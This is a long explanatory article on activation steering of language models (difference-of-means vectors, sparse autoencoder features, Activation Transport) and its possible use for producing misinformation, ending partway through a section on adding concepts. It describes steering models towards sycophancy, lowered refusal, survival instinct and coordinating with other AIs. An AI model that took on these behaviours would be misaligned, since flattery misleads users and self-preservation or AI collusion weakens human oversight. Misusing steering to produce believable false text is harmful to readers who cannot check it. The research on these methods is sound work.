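# Activation steering of language models and its possible use for misinformation

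## What is activation steering, and what counts as misinformation?

Activation steering is a way of changing what a language model writes by editing the numbers it computes while it runs. It leaves the prompt and the model's weights, the parameters learned in training, unchanged. Researchers have used it to shift the topic and sentiment of generated text, and to make chat models more or less likely to refuse requests or flatter the user. Misinformation is false or misleading content, whatever the intent behind it. The concern is that someone who can control a model's output more finely might also be able to produce false text that is more coherent and that more people believe.

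### How a language model produces the next word

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) gives the standard formula for the probability of a text of n tokens:

P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability of one token given all the tokens before it. To generate text, the model computes this probability for every token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one token, which is added to the text, and the process repeats.

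Before a language model can process the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens and replaces each with an ID number. In an example from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), "cat" has the ID 1777. The model then uses a lookup table to turn each ID into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds information about the token's position. In GPT-2-XL, an older model used in many steering experiments, each vector has 1,600 entries.

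The vectors now pass through a stack of layers. The usual account of this stage comes from Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Each token has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in. Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, write this as a sum, here in simplified notation:

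h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feedforward(ℓ)

The vector h(ℓ) is the residual stream of one token after layer ℓ. The attention part moves information between tokens, so that something about "Dallas" can reach the final "is", where the prediction has to happen. The feed-forward part works on each token's vector separately. The numbers in h(ℓ), like the other intermediate numbers in the network, are activations. After the last layer, L, the model rescales the final vector, multiplies it by a matrix W that gives one score per vocabulary token, and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one:

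P(next token) = softmax(W · norm(h(L)))

The favoured token for the Dallas sentence is "Austin". The DeepLearning.AI article *Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps* describes how researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced the steps by which their model Claude 3.5 Haiku gets there. The model first represented "Texas" in its activations, then combined this with the idea of naming a capital to produce "Austin". To check this, the researchers replaced the internal features for Texas with those for California, and the model produced "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained the word Dallas and the weights had not changed.

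Lombardo and colleagues studied how early in its layers a language model settles on its next token. In eight models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters, they trained a simple map at each layer to predict that token from the residual stream. In the earliest layers, the token the model eventually chose was already the leading candidate at about 20% of positions. The models used roughly the middle three fifths of their layers to narrow down the candidates, and the last fifth to put the chosen token into the form that the output step can use. In those middle layers the answer is partly present but still open, and an edit there has many layers left to act through.

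### What steering changes, and who can do it

The simplest form of steering adds the same vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer each time the model runs:

h(ℓ) → h(ℓ) + αv

Here v is the steering vector, a direction in activation space that researchers usually find by comparing the model's activations on contrasting texts. The number α is the steering strength. At zero the model behaves normally, and a negative value pushes the activations in the opposite direction. The edit fits the architecture because the layers also add to the same running sum, called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues note that information added to this stream persists unless a later layer deletes it. Other forms of steering apply a function to the activations, or change them in several small steps, instead of adding a fixed vector.

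People also adapt models in other ways, and these differ in where they intervene.

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Any interface that accepts text |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, through further training | The weights, or a training service from the provider |
| Editing output probabilities | The scores of candidate tokens, after the last layer | The token scores at each step |
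| Activation steering | The activations inside the network, during the run | The ability to read and overwrite activations |

*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) uses a landscape to compare three of the four methods. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting picks where a path through it starts, and steering deflects the path. Steering therefore makes no lasting change to the model, so an operator can switch it on for one request and off for the next. This is convenient, but Ostermann and colleagues warn that it also complicates attribution and accountability once a system is in use.

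The access column matters most for misuse. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) states that interventions of this kind require "white box" access, meaning access to the model's internals. Someone who can only exchange text with a closed model, through a chat window or an ordinary programming interface, can prompt it but cannot steer it. They can steer an open-weight model, because anyone can download its parameters. Developers can also steer their own closed models. Anthropic did so with Claude 3 Sonnet, strengthening an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge until the model's answers turned to the bridge.

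Researchers in this field use terms loosely. "Activation engineering" usually means much the same as activation steering. "Representation engineering" can be broader. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) survey more than 130 papers in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, and they also include methods that change a model's weights, provided these work through the model's internal representation of a concept. In this literature, a concept is any property a method tries to induce or remove, such as a topic, a tone or a behaviour.

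### Concepts as directions

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why adding one fixed list of numbers can make a text more cheerful instead of garbling it. According to this hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in activation space. It grew out of work on word vectors, where researchers found that taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives something close to "queen". The difference between "woman" and "man" seemed to work as a direction for gender that researchers could apply to other words.

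A little algebra shows why this would make steering work. Let f be a direction of length one that stands for positive sentiment. Any activation z splits into a part along f and a part at right angles to it:

z = z⊥ + a·f

The number a measures how much positive sentiment the activation carries. Adding αf gives z⊥ + (a + α)·f, which increases the coefficient of f by α and leaves z⊥, the part perpendicular to f, unchanged. If later layers use this coefficient as the strength of the sentiment, the text should become more positive and otherwise change little.

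Steering along f can also affect other concepts. If a second concept has direction g, also of length one and not at right angles to f, steering shifts the reading for g by α times the dot product of f and g. With a dot product of 0.3 and α = 2, the unintended shift is 0.6. Some overlap is probably unavoidable, because a space of d dimensions has room for only d directions that are all exactly perpendicular, while *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that linear directions can store a number of features exponential in the number of neurons. Braun cites two examples of overlap. In some word vectors, "doctor" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "nurse", and in one language model, steering towards positive sentiment also made the model refuse harmful requests less often.

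The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which all features are linear directions, from a weak one, in which some are. The strong version is false. Some transformer models, for example, store the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version has plenty of support, but the results depend on how one defines the concept. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers that read the activations could tell black discs from white ones only 62–75% of the time. When the classifiers instead distinguished "mine" from "yours", accuracy rose to 99%. Two other models had a linear representation for frequent pairings such as country and capital, but researchers found none for rarer ones such as company and chief executive.

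According to Lee and colleagues, the main mathematical arguments for linear directions apply only to a model's last layer, whereas steering tends to work best in the middle layers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of different claims. Steering can still work, because it needs only an approximate direction for a particular concept in a particular model, and Ostermann and colleagues defend it on that ground. But this means that success with sentiment is weak evidence about any other property. Lee and colleagues do list truthfulness, persuasion and political perspective among the supporting cases, each for particular models. However, finding a direction for persuasion in a model's activations does not show that the model's text will persuade anyone.

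### Early history

Each of the early steps made a steering direction easier to obtain. *Plug and Play Language Models* (Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues, 2019) paired GPT-2 with a small classifier for a topic or sentiment. At every token, it used the classifier's gradients, which point in the direction that most raises the classifier's score, to shift the model's stored activations before the model chose the next word. This required no retraining but took three to ten rounds of updates per token. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (Subramani, Suresh and Peters, 2022) instead searched for a fixed vector for each target sentence. Adding that vector made GPT-2 reproduce the sentence almost perfectly, and the difference between the average vectors of positive and negative reviews could reverse a review's sentiment. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*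 (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with subtraction, using the difference between the activations for two prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate". With a vector for weddings, over 90% of GPT-2-XL's completions contained wedding-related words, against about 2% without it. Because one pair of prompts makes a noisy vector, *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) averaged over hundreds of pairs. It also applied the method to Llama 2 Chat, a safety-trained conversational model, and could raise or lower most of the seven behaviours tested. Some later works, including *Angular Steering* (2025), cite the 2024 conference version of that paper under the name Rimsky.

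### Misinformation, coherence and believability

Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads with intent to deceive. Steering could contribute to either. Someone could edit activations to get false text and then spread it to deceive people, which would be disinformation. A vector meant to make a model friendlier might also make it less accurate, leading to misinformation that nobody intended.

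Coherence and believability are easy to confuse. Coherence is how well the parts of a text fit together, without contradiction, repetition or loss of topic. Believability is how likely readers are to accept what the text claims. One can judge coherence from the text alone, but believability depends on readers, so measuring it requires human participants.

Suppose a town library posts a notice that it will close on Monday for roof repairs, and that books due that day can be returned on Tuesday. The notice is coherent and true, and most readers will believe it. Now suppose the notice says that the library has moved to the Moon and that a shuttle leaves the car park every hour. This notice is also coherent, since its sentences fit together and stay on one subject, but nobody will believe it.

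The first notice can also be false with the same wording. It is misinformation if the repairs took place last year and a caretaker forgot to take it down, and disinformation if a prankster pinned it up to keep people away. The notice is equally coherent in all these cases, and equally believable to a passer-by who cannot check it. Making a text more believable is therefore not harmful in itself, since a true notice about a closure or a contaminated water supply ought to be believable.

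That is partly why steering is a dual-use technique, meaning it can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Panickssery and colleagues give a mild example with a vector for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. When a user proposed eating only dessert at every meal, Llama 2 praised the plan with the vector added and explained why it was a bad idea with the vector subtracted.

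## How is a steering vector made and added?

The best-known way to make a steering vector is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery and colleagues applied to Llama 2 Chat. It needs a set of questions with two possible answers, one showing the behaviour of interest and the other its opposite. For example, Braun tests for short-sightedness with a question that offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week.

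### Contrastive activation addition

Researchers write out each question twice. One copy ends with the letter of the short-sighted answer, say B, and the other with the letter of the patient answer, A. They run the model on both copies and record the residual stream at one layer, at the position of that final letter. This gives a positive activation h⁺ and a negative activation h⁻ for each question. The steering vector is the average difference over all N questions:

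v = (1/N) × Σ (h⁺ − h⁻)

Subtracting the average of the negative activations from the average of the positive ones gives the same vector, which is why many papers call this the difference of means.

The two copies differ in a single token, so the subtraction cancels most of what they share, such as the topic and the wording, but leaves the difference between the letters. If the short-sighted answer were always B, v would partly be a direction for writing "B". In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues therefore randomise which letter goes with which answer.

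Panickssery and colleagues made a vector in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, because the model only has to process the examples, without any training. To find how many pairs of examples are needed, Braun compared vectors from small samples with a vector from 500 pairs. He used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For most of his 36 datasets, 150 pairs were enough for a similarity above 0.95.

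Researchers add the vector at the layer where they recorded the activations, using the earlier formula, h′ = h + αv. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) add it at every generated token.

### A worked example

Suppose a model's activations have only three entries. The positive activations average (2, 1, 0) and the negative ones (0, 1, 1), so

v = (2, 1, 0) − (0, 1, 1) = (2, 0, −1)

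While writing, the model reaches the activation h = (1, 3, 2). With α = 0.5, steering changes it to

h′ = (1, 3, 2) + 0.5 × (2, 0, −1) = (2, 3, 1.5)

The second entry stays at 3, because the two averages agreed there.

Now suppose the model has to choose between two words, and the first and third entries of the activation are their scores. Before steering, the scores are 1 and 2, and the softmax gives the first word a probability of e¹ / (e¹ + e²), or about 27%. After steering, they are 2 and 1.5, and the probability is about 62%. An α of 1 would raise it to 88%, and an α of −0.5 would lower it to 8%.

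A real model has many more layers between the edit and the scores. These layers can amplify, cancel or otherwise alter the change, so researchers have to measure what a vector does.

### Steerability, layer and strength

The usual measure starts from logits, the scores before the softmax. For a question with a matching answer y⁺ and an opposite answer y⁻, the logit difference at strength α is

d(α) = logit(y⁺) − logit(y⁻)

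In the worked example, the logit difference is d(α) = −1 + 3α, a straight line with slope 3. Tan and colleagues measured the logit difference at seven strengths between −1.5 and 1.5, fitted a straight line through the results, and called its slope steerability. The vector works as intended if the slope is positive and has the opposite effect if it is negative. Logits suit this method better than probabilities because the softmax makes probabilities change nonlinearly with α. In the example, raising α from 0 to 0.5 increases the probability by 35 percentage points, but raising it from 0.5 to 1 adds only 26.

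Researchers choose the layer by trial. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with α at −1 and 1, and kept the one with the largest effect on held-out questions. The effect peaked a little before the middle of the network, at similar layers for all seven behaviours. Positive and negative activations began to separate about a third of the way through, sometimes suddenly from one layer to the next. Adarsh and colleagues instead pick the layer with the highest average steerability on a validation set.

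The strength α is a compromise, since a small value may change nothing and a large one damages the text, as a later section discusses. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, looked for the setting that expressed a style most strongly while an LLM judge still gave the text at least 75 out of 100 for coherence. Such settings do not carry over between models. Adarsh and colleagues used values up to 2 for a Llama model, 3 for a Gemma model and 4 for a Qwen model. The value of α also means little without the length of v, because doubling v and halving α gives exactly the same edit.

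### Other ways to find a direction

Difference of means has a simple mathematical justification. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, show that adding the mean of the differences brings the negative activations closer to their positive partners than adding any other fixed vector v, measured by the average of ‖h⁺ − h⁻ − v‖². This holds for the same reason that the mean of a set of numbers has the smallest average squared distance to them. The result only concerns distances between activations, so experiments are still needed to tell whether the text changes as intended.

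A linear probe is a classifier that detects a concept from a model's activations. It takes the dot product of each activation with a vector w and converts the result into a probability that the text shows the concept. Training adjusts w until the predictions fit the labels. Researchers can then steer the model along w. But w is trained only to separate activations with the concept from those without it, so it can be much too short to move one group onto the other, and its direction may also be wrong for this.

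The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. Some methods compute it from the differences h⁺ − h⁻, others from the activations themselves. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the ideal case for steering, the differences would not vary and so would have no principal component. In real data, the direction of greatest variation can be almost at right angles to the behaviour. A principal component also has no sign, since v and −v describe the same line. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, flips the vector if the negative examples score higher along it than the positive ones.

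Im and Li compared these methods on Llama 2 7B Chat, steering at the same layer each time and tuning the strength separately for each method. The table gives the percentage of test questions on which the steered model chose the intended answer.

| Behaviour | Difference of means | Principal component of differences | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 74 | 48 | 52 |
| Accepting correction | 90 | 68 | 82 |
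| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 64 | 48 | 50 |
| Refusal | 90 | 64 | 80 |
| Self-awareness | 80 | 32 | 36 |
| Survival instinct | 64 | 58 | 44 |
| Wealth seeking | 62 | 56 | 54 |

Difference of means ranks first in every row, although it leads the principal component by only six points for wealth seeking and survival instinct. All three methods compute a vector directly from recorded activations or labels. Researchers can also train the vector on the model's output, adjusting it until the desired responses become more likely. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) finds that such learned interventions tend to produce more of the intended effect for the same amount of side effects.

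### Sparse autoencoder features

The methods so far start from a chosen concept and look for its direction. Sparse autoencoders instead learn directions without labelled examples, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts an activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list. Each number belongs to a feature j, which has a direction dⱼ that the network uses to rebuild the activation. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) describes these directions as a dictionary of potential steering vectors.

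Researchers usually steer with a feature by clamping it, which means holding its number zⱼ at a chosen value c. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, also add back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. A little algebra then reduces the whole operation to

h′ = h + (c − zⱼ) dⱼ

This method also adds a vector, but the strength depends on how active the feature already was. It comes from work at Anthropic in 2024, the year of the Golden Gate Claude demonstration. That demonstration used a single striking feature, so it is weak evidence about features in general.

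In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested the technique on a much larger scale, with 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. An LLM judge gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The final score was their harmonic mean, which is low if any one of them is low. Sparse autoencoders scored lower than difference of means.

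Jørgensen and Hansen replied that the features had been badly chosen. They matched features to the tags that users give their posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, such as "baseball", and kept the best matches. On the same benchmark, the selected features performed almost as well as LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, but worse than prompting. Much of the earlier weakness therefore seems to come from the difficulty of finding and labelling the right feature. In practice, this also makes it harder to steer towards a property that has no good label.

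### Where to record the activations

The same formula can give different vectors if the activations come from different texts or token positions. Ye, Ran and colleagues (2026) varied only this choice in *Where Steering Signals Come From*. They steered three models towards targets such as mentioning coffee or using many emojis, and counted an answer as a success if a judge found it on target and readable. Activations from the last token of a prompt that asked for the behaviour, before any answer, gave an average success rate of 0.476. Averaging over the tokens of answers that already showed the behaviour gave 0.198. The last token of a prompt with its answer, the closest match to contrastive activation addition, gave 0.248. Ye and colleagues conclude that the best signal comes from just before the model produces the behaviour.

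Braun, by contrast, made vectors from seven types of prompt, with or without instructions, worked examples and a final answer letter, and found that no type clearly steered better than the rest. This was so even though some of the vectors were almost at right angles to each other, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07. The disagreement may come partly from the tests, because Braun measured the logit difference between two short answers, whereas Ye and colleagues judged free text, which gives a poor vector more ways to fail. If so, success on multiple-choice questions doesn't reliably predict how a vector will affect an article or a post.

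### How reliable steering vectors are

In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, Panickssery and colleagues used a steering vector with α = 1 to raise the average probability of the answer that accepts correction from 0.57 to 0.83. Their sycophancy vector, at the same strength, was meant to raise the average probability of the sycophantic answer but lowered it slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60.

Tan and colleagues were the first to study systematically how steering vectors affect individual inputs. They made vectors for 40 datasets, most of them about a model's stated personality and opinions, in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat. Steerability varied widely within each dataset, and in several datasets the vector had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half of the inputs. The question format was part of the cause. Some vectors worked much better when the intended answer was A, and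 others when it was B, even though the training examples were balanced. Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (a rank correlation of 0.77), which suggests that the difficulty depends mainly on the behaviour or its examples.

They also added instructions to the prompt that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors made without these instructions often still worked, but less well on average, and they transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model behaved similarly. This is a problem for any use of steering, good or bad, because people mostly want a vector to make the model do something it otherwise would not.

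Braun repeated the measurement with 36 of these datasets in the same Llama model and found that about a third of all inputs moved the wrong way, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. He also found two warning signs that are visible before steering. One is disagreement among the individual differences h⁺ − h⁻. When they point in different directions, they partly cancel in the average, leaving a short vector that represents few of the examples well. The individual differences were about twice as long as their average in the most steerable datasets and more than four times as long in the least steerable. The other sign is overlap between the positive and negative activations along the steering direction.

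In Braun's interpretation, some behaviours do not correspond to one direction, so no fixed vector can capture them. If so, better prompts would not help much, which fits his comparison of the seven prompt types. This is also a reason to use methods that move each activation by a different amount, such as the maps in the next section.

### Directions that steer the opposite way

Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found that some directions detect a concept well but suppress it when added. They made a difference-of-means vector for each attention head, one of the separate units that make up the attention part of a layer. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one such vector ranked a wealth-seeking text above a contrasting one 97% of the time, but adding more of it made the model's answers less wealth-seeking.

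They collected 45 of these inverted vectors and 45 regular ones, three of each for every combination of three models and five concepts. Because they searched for inverted vectors on purpose, the equal numbers do not show how common such vectors are, but the effect occurred in all three models and for all five concepts. Inverted vectors differ from the failures that Tan and colleagues describe, in which a vector works for most inputs but has the opposite effect on some. An inverted vector has the opposite effect on average, and consistently enough that reversing its sign makes it useful.

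Torop and colleagues can often spot these vectors without generating any text. They add the vector at one head and check whether later heads that detect the concept respond as if it were more or less present. This test sorted 82% of the 90 vectors correctly. They then applied it to inference-time intervention, an established method that steers many heads at once, and flipped the sign wherever the test indicated. Results improved in 27 of 30 experiments, by between 0.9% and 138%, and the three exceptions were all in the Qwen model. The finding implies that the probes in earlier work that detect truthfulness or slant in activations do not necessarily provide a way to steer it.

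### Thirty-six styles, and several vectors at once

Text that serves a purpose usually needs several properties at once, such as a particular subject, tone and format. Subbiah and colleagues tested how far steering vectors can help produce such text, using 36 stylistic preferences in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. They made each vector from responses with and without the style and used LLM judges to score the results.

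The vectors differed greatly in effectiveness, even with the layer and strength tuned for each style. Those for bullet points, step-by-step structure, rhetorical questions and formal or informal tone were among the ten most effective in both models. Those for rhyme, screenplay format, conditional sentences and third-person narration were among the ten least effective. The styles that worked tend to affect a whole text and resemble how chat models already write, while rhyme affects only the ends of lines.

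When Subbiah and colleagues used the vectors for writing summaries and emails instead of answering short general questions, many styles became weaker, more often in summaries than in emails. Tweet style became stronger in both models. The second test also used a different judge and scale, so the change of task may not explain all of the difference.

Combining vectors was harder. The researchers tried five ways of applying two at once, including adding them at different layers and removing the overlap between them first. On a scale of 0 to 100, the expression of the two styles fell by 16 to 40 points on average compared with using each vector alone. Stronger style also tended to come with less coherent text. In the Qwen model, the combination with the most coherent text (97 out of 100) had the weakest style (37). The best compromise scored 56 for style and 76 for coherence, but one of the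 two styles clearly dominated. With four vectors, most methods no longer produced the requested styles. Plain vector addition can therefore control some single properties fairly well, but it is poor at controlling the several properties that a convincing article would need.

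## What does it mean to transport activations instead of adding a vector?

Adding a steering vector moves every activation by the same amount, whereas activation transport moves each activation by an amount that depends on its current value. The aim is to make the activations of source text, such as toxic comments, end up distributed like those of target text, such as harmless comments. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues at Apple, 2024) introduced one such method, Activation Transport (AcT). AcT handles each entry of the activation vector separately, so "activation" here usually means a single number.

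### What a constant shift leaves out

Across many source sentences, the values of one activation have a mean m₁ and a standard deviation σ₁, which measures their spread. Across target sentences, the same activation has a mean m₂ and a standard deviation σ₂. Adding m₂ − m₁ to every source value moves the mean to m₂ but leaves the standard deviation at σ₁.

Suppose the source values are 2, 4 and 6 and the target values are 1, 2 and 3. The means are 4 and 2, so a mean shift subtracts 2 from each source value and gives 0, 2 and 4. The middle value matches the target, but 0 and 4 fall outside the target text's range of 1 to 3. When the source values are less spread out than the target values, the shifted values are too close together.

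Apple's *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (2025), a plain-language account of the method, explains that shifted activations can end up far from any that occurred in training, and the model's later layers may then behave unpredictably. Rodríguez and colleagues found that toxic and non-toxic sentences produce activations with different spreads in the open-weight model Gemma2-2B. A constant shift therefore cannot reproduce the target distribution exactly.

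### Matching sorted values

Optimal transport is the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another while minimizing a measure of total movement, usually the sum of squared distances. With equal numbers of source and target values, this means pairing each source value with a different target value so that the measure is minimized.

For single numbers, the cheapest pairing goes in order, smallest with smallest and largest with largest. To see why, take two source values a < a′ and two target values b < b′. Pairing them crosswise costs more than pairing them in order, and the difference is

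(a − b′)² + (a′ − b)² − (a − b)² − (a′ − b′)² = 2(a′ − a)(b′ − b)

which is always positive. Moving 1 and 3 to 2 and 6, for example, costs 1 + 9 = 10 in order and 25 + 1 = 26 crosswise. Undoing a crossing always lowers the cost, so the best pairing has none. For whole distributions the same rule works with percentiles, and a value at the 90th percentile of the source moves to the 90th percentile of the target.

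AcT pairs examples by sorting their activation values, so it does not need matched examples, unlike contrastive activation addition. It can use a few hundred toxic sentences and a few hundred unrelated harmless ones. The pairs differ between activations because the sentence with the highest value for one may have a middling value for another.

### A straight line for each activation

The full percentile rule would require a long table for each of what may be millions of activations. Rodríguez and colleagues replace it with a straight line and call the result Linear-AcT:

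T(a) = ωa + β

The slope ω stretches or squeezes the values, and β shifts them. Both come from a least-squares fit to the sorted pairs (aᵢ, bᵢ):

ω = Σ (aᵢ − m₁)(bᵢ − m₂) / Σ (aᵢ − m₁)²

β = m₂ − ωm₁

If the source values are 1, 2 and 3 and the target values are 2, 4 and 6, the means are 2 and 4, and the deviations are −1, 0, 1 and −2, 0, 2. The numerator is 2 + 0 + 2 = 4 and the denominator is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, so ω = 2 and β = 4 − 2 × 2 = 0. The resulting map, T(a) = 2a, turns 1, 2, 3 into 2, 4, 6, whereas a mean shift adds 2 to each value and gives 3, 4, 5.

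The 2024 version of the paper misprints the formula, with the target's deviations in the denominator instead of the source's. In the example, this would make the slope 4/8 = 0.5 and the output 3.5, 4, 4.5, squeezing together values that should spread out. Least squares divides by the variance of the input, here the source, and the conference version (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2025) has the correct formula. *Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026), which reports an independent test of AcT at Oxford, also divides by the source's variance.

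The slope also equals rσ₂/σ₁, where r is the correlation between the two sorted lists. If the distributions have the same shape, r is 1 and the slope is the ratio of the spreads. If the spreads are also equal, the slope is 1 and the map becomes a mean shift, a + m₂ − m₁. Rodríguez and colleagues call this map Mean-AcT and use it as a baseline.

### Choosing how far to move

To apply only part of the map, AcT mixes the old value with the new one:

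T(a, λ) = (1 − λ)a + λT(a)

At λ = 0 the activation stays the same, and at λ = 1 it is fully transported. In the example, λ = 0.5 gives 1.5a, so 1, 2, 3 become 1.5, 3, 4.5. Both the mean and the spread are halfway between source and target. Adding half the mean shift instead would give 2, 3, 4, with the spread unchanged.

Rodríguez and colleagues present λ as easier to interpret than the strength α of a steering vector, because λ has a natural end point. This advantage is limited, because for Mean-AcT the formula reduces to a + λ(m₂ − m₁), which is ordinary vector addition with α = λ. A difference-of-means vector has the same end point if it isn't rescaled. Experiments would have to show whether λ = 1 is also the best setting.

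A map fitted to a few hundred sentences is least reliable at the extremes, where there are few examples. When removing a concept, AcT therefore leaves an activation unchanged if it falls outside the range of the source sample, which the researchers call the transport support. If the source values range from 1 to 3, a new value of 5 would stay at 5 instead of moving to 10. This rule creates a jump at the edge, since 3 moves to 6 while 3.1 stays where it is, but in tests on Gemma2-2B it balanced toxicity and perplexity better than transporting every activation. Rodríguez and colleagues drop the restriction when adding a concept. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) similarly uses a "support gate" that leaves unfamiliar activations unchanged.

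### Fitting one layer after another

AcT usually edits many layers, and each edit changes what the later layers receive. For example, two layers might both have a source mean of 2 and a target mean of 4, with the second passing on the first's output unchanged. If researchers fit both maps to the unsteered model, each adds 2 and the final mean is 6. AcT avoids this overshoot by fitting the first layer's map, running the model again with that map in place, and then fitting the second, which adds nothing because the mean is already 4.

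In practice, fitting the layers in sequence worked only slightly better than fitting them all at once. It left 0.56% of outputs toxic instead of 0.65% on Gemma2-2B, and 1.35% instead of 1.38% on Llama3-8B. These differences are well within the variation between runs.

The finished map needs only two numbers per activation, or about 0.9 megabytes for the normalisation layers of Gemma2-2B. If λ is fixed, developers can also merge the map into the weights of a neighbouring linear layer, so that it adds no computation. The result is an ordinary model file with no separate steering step, so steering the model in this way also means changing its weights. Developers cannot merge the map if they use the support restriction, because leaving some values unchanged is not a linear operation.

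### Earlier methods as special cases

Rodríguez and colleagues show that many earlier methods fit the formula ωa + β and differ only in how they choose the two numbers.

| Method | ω | β |
|---|---|---|
| Activation addition, from one pair of prompts | 1 | Difference between the two prompts |
| Contrastive activation addition | 1 | Difference of means |
| Inference-time intervention, classifier version | 1 | Direction from a linear classifier |
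| AURA | Between 0 and 1 | 0 |
| Mean-AcT | 1 | Difference of means |
| Linear-AcT | Fitted | Fitted |

AURA reduces toxicity by shrinking activations according to how well they distinguish toxic from harmless text. Comparing the methods by formula is useful, but it only describes the form of the edit. A classifier's direction also fits the formula, although nobody chose it to map one distribution onto another. Contrastive activation addition records activations at a single token, while AcT averages them over all the tokens of a sentence. On Gemma2-2B, fitting AcT to the last token lowered toxicity further than using the average (to 0.47% rather than 0.70%) but did more damage to the model's general knowledge.

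### Toxicity

To test AcT on toxicity, Rodríguez and colleagues gave two open-weight models 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic continuations, and used a classifier to count the toxic outputs. For each method, they chose the strength that gave the lowest toxicity while raising the model's perplexity on Wikipedia sentences by less than 1. They also measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

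| Model and method | Toxic outputs (%) | Wikipedia perplexity | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B, unsteered | 4.17 | 13.98 | 53.1 |
| Inference-time intervention | 0.74 | 14.90 | 52.6 |
| Mean-AcT | 0.54 | 14.21 | 51.6 |
| Linear-AcT | 0.56 | 14.79 | 51.3 |
| Llama3-8B, unsteered | 5.80 | 9.06 | 65.3 |
| Inference-time intervention | 1.60 | 9.48 | 64.7 |
| Mean-AcT | 1.38 | 9.56 | 64.7 |
| Linear-AcT | 1.35 | 9.56 | 64.5 |

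By this count, Linear-AcT cut toxicity by a factor of 7.5 in Gemma2-2B and 4.3 in Llama3-8B. An LLM judge found more toxicity throughout and a smaller improvement, from 13.4% to 4.1% in Gemma2-2B and from 15.0% to 6.7% in Llama3-8B. The reduction is large on either measure, but MMLU scores fell by 1.8 and 0.8 points, respectively.

Mean-AcT did about as well as Linear-AcT on both models, and it raised perplexity less on Gemma2-2B. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that matching the spread, the main idea behind Linear-AcT, helps to reduce toxicity. Linear-AcT did keep the outputs slightly more varied. Apple's plain-language account leaves Mean-AcT out of its summary tables, which makes the gap between Linear-AcT and simpler methods look wider.

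AcT worked best at λ = 1 in each case in the table, but the choice of layer still mattered. Steering the feed-forward layers of Llama3-8B worked best at λ = 0.8, where it reduced toxicity only to 2.23% and lowered the MMLU score by 3.4 points.

Dixon and colleagues confirmed the result for Gemma-2-2B, where AcT lowered toxicity from 3.3% to 0.5% on prompts from the same collection. In a smaller Llama model, Llama-3.2-3B, toxicity fell only from 3.6% to 1.9%.

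### Adding a concept

Adding a topic constrains a model's output more than removing toxicity does, because the model has to write about something in particular. Rodríguez and colleagues tried adding seven concepts, such as football, clouds and churches. For each concept, they fitted a map from 700 general sentences to 700 about the concept. They had Gemma2-2B continue the phrase "Once upon a time" 500 times at each strength, and an LLM judge decided whether each text was about the concept.

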